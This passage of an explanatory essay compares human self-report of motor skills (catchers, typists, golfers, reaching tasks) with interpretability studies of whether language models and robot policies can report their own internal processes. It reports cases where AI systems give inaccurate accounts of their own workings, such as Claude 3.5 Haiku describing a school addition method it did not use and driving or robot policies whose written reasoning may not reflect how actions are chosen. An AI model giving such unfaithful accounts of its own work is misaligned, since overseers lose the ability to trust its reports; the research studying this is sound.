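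Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, describe the theory that the patient D.F. helped to inspire. In this theory, one pathway in the brain, the ventral stream, constructs what we consciously see, and another, the dorsal stream, uses vision to control actions. People with optic ataxia have the opposite problem to D.F.'s. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, they can describe what they see fluently but have great difficulty acting on it.

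*Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that D.F. also has damage in the parietal cortex, which belongs to the dorsal stream, so her injuries don't separate the two pathways neatly. This matters for the two-pathway theory, but the inference from "she can't report it" to "she doesn't represent it" fails if even one person represents something she can't report. Her case doesn't show how common this is in people without brain damage.

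### Corrections that people don't notice

In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had healthy people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid each person's hand and showed the line from a computer screen. In some trials, the computer made the line veer to one side by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, and people kept the visible line straight by moving their hand towards the other side. When asked which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed. Nine misjudged even the direction, while four got it right. Answers were still poor in another session, when people drew a line with their eyes closed instead of speaking.

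People notice large disturbances to their movements, so Fourneret and Jeannerod's suggestion that people are not aware of signals generated by their own movements is too strong. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people doing a tracking task couldn't tell a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although it changed how they moved, but they noticed one of 60 degrees. People can still miss substantial changes in effort. In *Altered visual feedback from an embodied avatar unconsciously influences movement amplitude*, people saw a virtual arm in place of their own. When its movements were altered, they adjusted their muscle activity to compensate, but only 3 of 27 suspected that anything was wrong.

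In the line-drawing task, people may not have needed to represent their hand's direction. Someone who pushes left whenever the visible line drifts right will keep it straight, whichever direction her hand is actually moving. So the experiment is much better evidence that people make corrections they can't report than that they have representations they can't report.

### What catchers say about their own eyes

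The rule for catching a high ball makes tan α rise steadily, where α is the angle of the catcher's gaze. The angle itself therefore keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It seems easy to report, because most people can tell whether they are looking up or down.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to move forwards or back to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he got the rule wrong. Some of the others credited experience but couldn't say what they had learned from it. The rest said they judged by where the ball reached its highest point. They can't be doing that, because fielders start running the right way before the ball gets there, and a catcher can't tell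 by looking when it has.

The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to a group of students and asked how it would change for different throws. For a ball caught at eye level, the students scored only 28 per cent on average, even with half marks for partly correct answers, although they did well on balls that fell short or flew overhead. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A third of the students thought their gaze would rise and then fall symmetrically.

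Nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, and after each throw they picked one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. For each student, the researchers examined the catch closest to eye level. Film showed that every student's gaze had risen throughout, at a slowing rate, but only one student chose that description. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end.

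The six were nearly right, because the rise does slow down. Reed and colleagues reply that people in an earlier experiment had controlled this change at even steeper angles, so it must be detectable. But this shows only that whatever guides people's running can detect the change, not that they can see it consciously. The two students who thought their gaze had dropped are a more convincing case. They seem to have reasoned that their eyes must come down because the ball does, and to have believed this over what they had just experienced.

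David Shanks and Mark St. John had proposed two requirements for experiments like this. The information that people fail to report must be the information that controls their behaviour, and the experimenter must give them a fair chance to report it. The second requirement mattered here, because people who could choose from a list right after a catch averaged 53 per cent for balls at eye level, while those who had to imagine the throw and describe it themselves averaged 28 per cent.

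The other requirement is harder to be sure about, because a catcher who used an internal model might move her eyes in the same way. Reed and colleagues answer that whatever catchers track must be closely tied to the angle of gaze, so if catchers were conscious of it, they could work out how the angle changes. This seems to overestimate how well people do geometry.

Shanks and St. John also argued that a rule might be held in the connection strengths of a neural network. Because nobody could report connection strengths, they wouldn't count a failure to report such a rule as evidence of unconscious knowledge. Reed and colleagues agree that the catching rule is probably held that way, but they see no reason not to call it knowledge, or a representation. Cummins would say that such a network executes the rule without representing it. Either way, the catcher knows that she is trying to catch the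 ball but doesn't know how she gets to it.

### Typists and the blank keyboard

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested people on something that seems even easier to state: where the letters are on a keyboard. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that 100 people typed 72 words a minute on average, with 94 per cent accuracy. Given 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard, they placed an average of only 15 correctly. Snyder and colleagues also cued people's memories and tested whether they could recognise the right locations, and still found their knowledge incomplete and inaccurate.

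Getting 15 of the 26 letters right is far better than guessing, so typists know a fair amount about the keyboard, but much less than their typing would suggest.

Skilled typists might have learned the QWERTY layout consciously and then forgotten it as their typing became automatic. To test this, researchers had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which puts the letters in different places. After about two hours of practice, the typists could place 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, which was no better than their knowledge of QWERTY. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, concluded that typists never consciously learn the layout. This counts against the idea, which Dreyfus shared, that a skill begins with rules the learner can state. However, the typists took the test only after they had become reasonably proficient, so they may have relied on conscious knowledge in the first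 few minutes and quickly lost it.

Typists can also find out what they know by typing. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists judged the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Those who only imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who looked at it or those who typed the two letters first. A typist who types the letters first learns where the keys are from her finger movements, much as the tennis player learned about her crosscourt returns from the video.

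### Two ways to question a golfer

In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers to write down what they had done in their most recent putt. The novices listed about two more steps than the experts about the mechanics of the stroke, such as how they held the putter. Psychologists call experts' poor memory for such details expertise-induced amnesia. Beilock and Carr took it as a sign that skilled putting doesn't need step-by-step attention. *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution* describes a related experiment in which experienced golfers putted just as accurately while listening for particular words.

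In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson object to how Beilock and Carr questioned golfers. The golfers had to describe their putt so that a friend could make the same one, which called for instructions rather than memories of the putt. One expert wrote that he looked at the target, took the putter back and swung through the ball. Arsal and colleagues point out that an observer could have written most of that. The golfers had also made at least 70 putts by then, so they may have had little left to think about.

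Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had earlier set out how to get more reliable reports. People should say their thoughts aloud as they have them, without explaining or describing what they are doing. They should practise this beforehand, and the task must leave them time to speak. A review that Arsal and colleagues cite found that thinking aloud this way slows people down but doesn't make them less accurate, whereas explaining what they are doing changes how they perform. Similarly, Flegal and Anderson found in *Overthinking skilled motor performance* that after describing their putting in detail, the more skilled golfers had more trouble regaining their earlier standard.

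Arsal and colleagues followed Ericsson and Simon's procedure with 52 golfers. Half had an average handicap of about 4, and the other half averaged about 23 (lower is better). The better golfers voiced about six relevant thoughts per putt, and the weaker ones about four. Much of the difference came from thoughts about strategy, such as judging the distance or choosing a path for the ball. The better golfers voiced more thoughts on longer putts and when they putted from a new place rather than repeating the last putt. On average, golfers voiced less than one thought per putt about the mechanics of the stroke, and the two groups did not differ reliably in this.

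These results support Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain's view that experts keep control of strategy, and Montero's claim that they often think about what they are doing. The experimenter knew which golfers were better and could have encouraged them to talk more, although everyone received the same instructions. The golfer Jack Nicklaus also said he took a long time over putts because he was thinking about the speed, the line and the grain of the grass.

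But the golfers did most of this thinking before they swung, so we can't learn from their reports what controlled the putter once it was moving. We can't use Ericsson and Simon's method to find out what controls a return of serve either, because the player has no time to speak.

### Asking people where they are aiming

Jordan Taylor, John Krakauer and Richard Ivry devised a task that separates what a person can report about a single movement from what she can't. *Individual differences in explicit and implicit visuomotor learning and working memory capacity* describes a replication. People reach for a target without seeing their hand, and a cursor shows them where it went. The computer then rotates the cursor's path by 45 degrees, so people have to reach well to one side of the target to hit it. Before each reach, they see numbers spaced five degrees apart around the target and say which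 one they are aiming at.

The experimenter knows where the hand went and where the person said she was aiming, so she can calculate the rest:

unreported adjustment = direction of hand − reported aim

Suppose the cursor goes 45 degrees anticlockwise of the hand. A person says she will aim 30 degrees clockwise of the target, but her hand goes 42 degrees clockwise. She has made a 12-degree adjustment that she didn't report, and the cursor misses the target by only three degrees.

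An earlier experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer suggests that the two parts are separate. As *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* recounts, they told people exactly how the cursor would be rotated and had them aim 45 degrees in the opposite direction. This worked almost perfectly at first, but then people got steadily worse, even though they were following the right strategy. An unconscious process was probably correcting the gap between where they aimed and where the cursor went. Their aim already allowed for the rotation, so the extra correction carried the cursor past the target.

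Practice doesn't seem to make people's adjustments entirely unconscious. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, trained people for five days and found that the unreported adjustment still levelled off. This counts against the idea that an expert's aiming eventually becomes automatic, although five days is very little compared with the years of practice needed for an expert tennis serve.

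The method has two weaknesses. Asking people where they are aiming may make them think about aiming when they otherwise wouldn't. *Distinct patterns of connectivity with the motor cortex reflect different components* avoided this by asking only after the learning was over. The calculation also counts everything a person leaves out of her answer as unconscious, including any error she makes in putting her aim into numbers. But neither weakness can explain why Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants drifted away from an aim they knew to be right.

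### Do people only have theories about themselves?

In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their behaviour. When people explain what they did, they rely on theories about what usually causes such behaviour, which an observer could apply just as well. The catchers who thought their gaze must fall with the ball fit this description closely. So do Dreyfus's Air Force instructors, who believed they followed a scanning rule but moved their eyes differently.

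The evidence on skill doesn't justify dismissing self-report in general, though Nisbett and Wilson's thesis is often used to do so. When Mazzoni and Krakauer told people to aim 45 degrees to the side of the target, people did so, and the cursor hit the target straight away. The aim they could state must have been guiding their hands. An observer who saw only the cursor land on the target would not have known where they were aiming. Nisbett and Wilson could accept this, since they allowed that people know their own current plans, and their thesis concerns how a plan produces a movement.

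What people can say about a skill sometimes matches what they have learned. *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition* (Tran and Pashler, 2017) describes a computer game in which a fast-moving "demon" disappeared behind a barrier and came out on the left or the right. For some players, the height of its horns predicted the side, but nobody told them this. Those who could state the rule afterwards waited for the demon on the correct side, while those who couldn't did no better than players whose demons moved unpredictably.

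In this game, players' failure to report the rule was good evidence that they hadn't learned it. Catching is different because people clearly have some way of getting to the ball, whatever they say about it. So a failure to report something counts against a representation only when we have no better evidence, such as accurate performance, that the person has the information.

Skilled people can also report some things that less skilled people can't. *A sense of distance and movement characteristics of golfers* cites studies in which experts predicted the results of their own actions more accurately than non-experts did, apparently by using information from their movements. An expert who can feel that a putt will stop short may be unable to say what the feeling consists of, but she is drawing on more than a general theory of golf.

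### Why the aim is easier to report than the method

People can usually report what they are aiming at and the strategy they have chosen. They are much worse at reporting the rule that turns what they sense into movement (the control law) or the angles of their joints as they move.

One reason may be that people have to be able to adjust their aims in response to words. A coach can tell a player to serve wide, and the player can ask whether that is wise against this opponent. This exchange would be impossible if her aim had no connection to the states she uses in conversation and reasoning. A control law doesn't need such a connection. As Reed and colleagues point out, nobody tells children how to catch. Adults tell them to watch the ball, and the children learn the rest by trying.

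Reed and colleagues also suggest that it helps that conscious beliefs can't change the control law. Someone who ran so that her gaze rose and then fell, as many people think it should, would never catch the ball. Even if the separation has this benefit, that isn't evidence that it evolved for that reason. Catchers may never have needed to describe what their eyes do.

What a person can report about her skill also depends on how she controls her actions. Ian Waterman, who lost proprioception at 19, has to attend to limb positions that other people hardly notice. Golfers sometimes think about their elbows, and a coach can teach a player to notice the angle of her racket.

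What people can report about their skill isn't the same as what they represent internally. A player's nervous system probably estimates her arm's position during a serve, but few players could say where their arm is at that moment.

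## What trained AI systems can and cannot report about their competence

We can at least ask a tennis player where her arm is. Lee's walking robot, the cheese-seeking network and the Sokoban networks output only movements, so they cannot answer questions. This is not evidence that any part of their competence is hidden, because they would be unable to answer even if we understood all of it. For example, researchers can read the Sokoban networks' plans from their internal activity, even though the networks cannot state them.

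Only systems that can both perform a task and talk about it can report on their competence. These include language models and some robot policies that write out their reasoning before they move. Researchers can compare these systems' reports with the internal activity behind the behaviour, which they can rarely do with people.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for a simple sum done by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic.

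They first built a stand-in for part of the network out of 30 million features, similar to the ones Swann and colleagues found in π0.5. To find out what a feature does in arithmetic, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. For a particular sum, they then worked backwards from the answer to see which features had contributed to it, and which earlier features had activated those.

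For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The stand-in only approximates the real network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked its predictions by intervening on the real one. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and adding 36 to it gives 1995, which the model predicted. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

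The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". This is the standard school method, but when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

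This is good evidence that a language model can do something well and describe its method wrongly. The description was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. The evidence also covers only one kind of sum in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The question put to the model was also very general, and it might have answered a more specific one correctly.

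### Three ways for a report to be right

A correct description of the two paths would not have shown that the model had access to them. A system has access to an internal state if the state itself determines the report, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A system can also infer what it does from its own outputs, as the tennis player learned about her crosscourt returns from video, or rely on general knowledge about similar systems. A model whose training text includes articles about the addition study might say that it adds along two paths whether or not it does.

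Researchers use different controls against these alternatives:

| What the experimenter does | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Trains the model to have preferences chosen at random, and compares its reports with an untrained model's | General knowledge |
| Asks in a new conversation, where the model's earlier choices don't appear | Inference from outputs |
| Counts a report only if it comes before any output that gives the answer away | Inference from outputs |
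| Changes an internal state at random and checks whether the report changes to match | General knowledge |
| Tests whether a classifier that sees only the prompt does just as well | Nothing by itself, but it shows whether the task requires access |

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied the last control to two earlier experiments. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model had learned from examples to predict which group a new sentence belonged to. Simple classifiers that saw only the words did at least as well as the model. Singh and colleagues then chose groups that still depended on the model's activity but no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell nearly to the level it would reach by always naming the larger group. So the original success doesn't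 show that the model had access to its own activity.

### Reports of trained-in behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of behaviour, such as risky choices, without describing the behaviour to them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could then say fairly accurately whether they tended to seek or avoid risks. Nothing in the conversation indicated which, so the models couldn't have inferred it from their earlier choices. But training a model to take risks might also have made it more likely to call itself a risk-taker, without giving it any way to examine its own tendencies.

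Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give some support to this simpler explanation in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They produced accurate self-descriptions by training only the simplest kind of adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network. Adding one fixed pattern to the network's activity reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect. Perhaps a single change makes a model both act boldly and describe itself as bold. The self-descriptions also depended on separate representations for different tasks, which counts against a general ability to inspect whatever training has changed.

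Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detailed reports. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos. The options differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each respect a random weight, ω, between −100 and +100. If *o*₁ to *o*₅ are an option's values on the five attributes, its score is

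score = ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + ω₃*o*₃ + ω₄*o*₄ + ω₅*o*₅

and the character picks the option with the higher score. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights. They worked out which weights the trained models were actually using from 5,000 new choices. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlations between the reported weights and those in use were:

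| Who made the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, also trained on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for a bit less than a third of the variation in the weights. The models could not have achieved this correlation through general knowledge or by looking back at their earlier choices. The models that reported on examples of other characters' weights did nearly as well as people have done in similar studies, where the highest correlation so far is about 0.80.

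The extra training also improved reports about choices for which the models had received no random weights, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of access, because the model could use general knowledge of what such a character would like to produce both the choice and the report.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. As with Betley's risk-seeking models, learning the weights may have created a disposition to report them. Even so, the models learned a competence from examples alone and could then report much of what they had learned, unlike the catchers who couldn't describe how their own gaze moved.

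### Inserting a concept and asking about it

A stronger test of access is to change a model's internal state and immediately ask the model about it, so that the model can't rely on a description learned in training. Jack Lindsey, the addition study's lead author, did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

He got a pattern of activity for "bread" by recording a model's activity after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity after the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". He told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" into its activity, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it answered. He counted an answer as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it. If the model had mentioned bread first, it could have inferred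 the inserted thought from its own words.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an insertion. An insertion might simply make a model more inclined to say yes, so Lindsey also inserted the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The models didn't say yes more often. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used the same kind of control, with questions such as whether the Earth is flat. It also asked models which of several sentences contained the insertion, a question that a general inclination to say yes wouldn't help them answer.

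Most trials still failed. In one, the inserted concept was "ocean", and the model responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the response even though the model reported no injected thought.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. If he also inserted the pattern for bread into its activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. So its claim about its intention depended partly on its earlier activity, not just on the text of the conversation. The result also shows that an experimenter can cause a model to make a false claim about its intentions, because the model had never chosen to say "bread".

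### What the replications found

Researchers have since repeated the main test on models whose internal activity anyone can examine. The finding that models can detect an inserted concept has held up better than the finding that they can name it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two large models could often tell that something had been inserted, but their wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the real concept. Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple". The paper concludes that the models detect a disturbance and then make up its content, and compares this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

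*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, detects a concept inserted into its internal activity. Some features just after the point of insertion respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts of the network. Before its training as an assistant, the model said it detected an insertion about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers gave no evidence of an insertion. Training on pairs of better and worse answers seems to produce the ability to detect insertions, since this step did so in another model whose training stages are public.

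Assistant training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false claims rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models denied insertions even though the probabilities they assigned to possible answers reflected them. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks access to a state, since training may have taught it what to say.

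Singh and colleagues think this approach shows less than it seems to, because "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's test. To separate the two claims, they added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as alterations of their activity, even when told to distinguish the two cases. A rule that printed "someone altered my activity" whenever the activity got too strong could pass the original test without representing anything about itself. Singh's team couldn't test Lindsey's own models, which only Anthropic can examine in this way.

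This objection is convincing against the claim that the models know *what happened* to them. It is weaker against the claim that a report can depend on an internal state, because in the successful trials it did. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the model to have a second state that represents the first. People may often fail to meet that standard too when they say that a putt felt short.

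### Information in use but not ready to be said

A model might have reportable states alongside others that it uses without being able to report them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for this division in Anthropic's models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity there, **h**, would change the activity in the final layer, **h**′, at the same word or later ones:

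*J* = average of ∂**h**′/∂**h**

They averaged across a thousand texts so that *J* reflects what the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, not just its effect in one sentence. This gives a direction in the model's activity for every word in its vocabulary. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the direction for "soccer" was active before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's full representation of each item into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the much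 larger remainder.

This result is partly built into the method, because the researchers selected these directions for their effect on what the model says. A more informative experiment tested whether the model uses information that is not in the J-space. The researchers showed it passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue in the same format, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear. In one case it answered 46, and after the same swap it answered 65.

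So the model can use a count for one task without having it in reportable form, and can put it into that form when a question requires it. The patient D.F., by contrast, couldn't describe the slot however researchers asked. The model may still be able to report information that is missing from the J-space at a given moment. The lens may also miss some reportable information, since it covers only concepts that a single vocabulary item can express.

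The study also found that while Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space one after another. A model may therefore be able to report its intermediate results but not the features that produce them. Nobody has shown that the two paths used to add 36 and 59 lie outside the J-space, but that would fit the model's false account of them. The model would then resemble people who can state their aim but not the rule that gets them to the ball.

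### Robots that write down their reasons

Many vision-language-action models take instructions but output only movements. Others first generate a short reasoning text, such as which object to pick up and where it is, then produce movements that can depend on it. Engineers hope operators can read this text to learn what the robot is about to do. But *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) points out that existing models usually learn the connection between text and movement only from demonstrations, with no separate training to make the two agree. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that imitating demonstrations can't guarantee that the text affects the movement.

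Changing a policy's written reasoning can test whether that reasoning affects its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction determines the task. Naming the wrong object in the instruction made the policy fail much more often. The researchers then replaced its reasoning with the text it would have written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success even though the instruction was still wrong, so the text was clearly helping to control the arm.

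According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), changing the names of objects in a policy's reasoning affected its success, but changing the order of the steps or the spatial terms did not. If the policy writes "move left, then down to the cup", we can take "cup" fairly seriously as its aim, but we shouldn't rely on "left, then down" to tell us how it gets there.

Even the word "cup" works more like an instruction than a report. The policy writes the text before it moves, so the text can be accurate because it causes the arm to reach for the cup, even if it doesn't describe an aim the policy already had. People can do something similar when they announce a plan and then follow it.

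In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues study driving policies that write a reason for a manoeuvre and then predict the car's path. They distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy chose its action. Under their strict definition of the second kind, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning must make the car turn right, and the camera images must not be able to keep it in its lane by bypassing the reasoning.

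One study compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. The first had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the second had received further training by reward. The second often predicted better paths, even where an annotator judged its reasoning equal to or worse than the first version's. The comparison is small and the paper calls the result inconclusive, but it shows how a policy's driving can improve without its explanations improving.

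Foutter and colleagues then trained a policy to write reasoning that agreed with the scene, with itself and with the chosen path. On their measure, its reasoning was 4 per cent more faithful than the leading method's and 18 per cent more faithful than that of a policy trained only to reduce errors in its path. The policy also responded better when they edited rare hazards into or out of the images. Consistency makes the reasons more believable, but they acknowledge that a policy can write perfectly consistent reasons and still choose its action in some other way.

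A mismatch can also come from poor execution. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the gap between reasoning and action as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome. A robot that writes "pick up the cup" and then knocks it over has such a gap, but it may have stated its aim accurately. To distinguish a false report from a clumsy movement, researchers need to know the policy's aim as well as the outcome.

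### Is learned competence hidden from self-report?

Neither the phenomenological literature nor the literature on embodied control shows that a trained system's reports about its own competence are unreliable. If Dreyfus were right that nothing inside an absorbed player represents her goal, a player who reported no such representation would be correct. An account of human experience also gives no reason to expect a language model to share the limits of human self-report, because the model acquires its skills and its ways of describing them very differently.

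Whether a system can report on its skill depends on which of its states affect what it says. We can't work that out from how well it acts or how simple its controller is. Herbert succeeded without an explicit goal, but that doesn't mean its competence was hidden. It couldn't describe its skill, but it couldn't describe anything else either. If an engineer gave Herbert a voice and connected it to the beam between its fingers, it could announce every can it grasped, and its grip would work exactly as before.

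Comparing systems' reports with their internal states gives direct evidence of what they can report, and the results vary by system and by question. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added numbers, while GPT-4o could describe much of what it had learned about Macbeth's preferences in condos, and its descriptions improved with training. Grant and colleagues set the goal of π0.5, a robot policy, by changing its internal state. A useful test for robot skill would be to do the same in a policy that also writes out its reasoning. If the arm went for the bowl while the written reasoning still named the cup, the policy would have a goal that was missing from its report.
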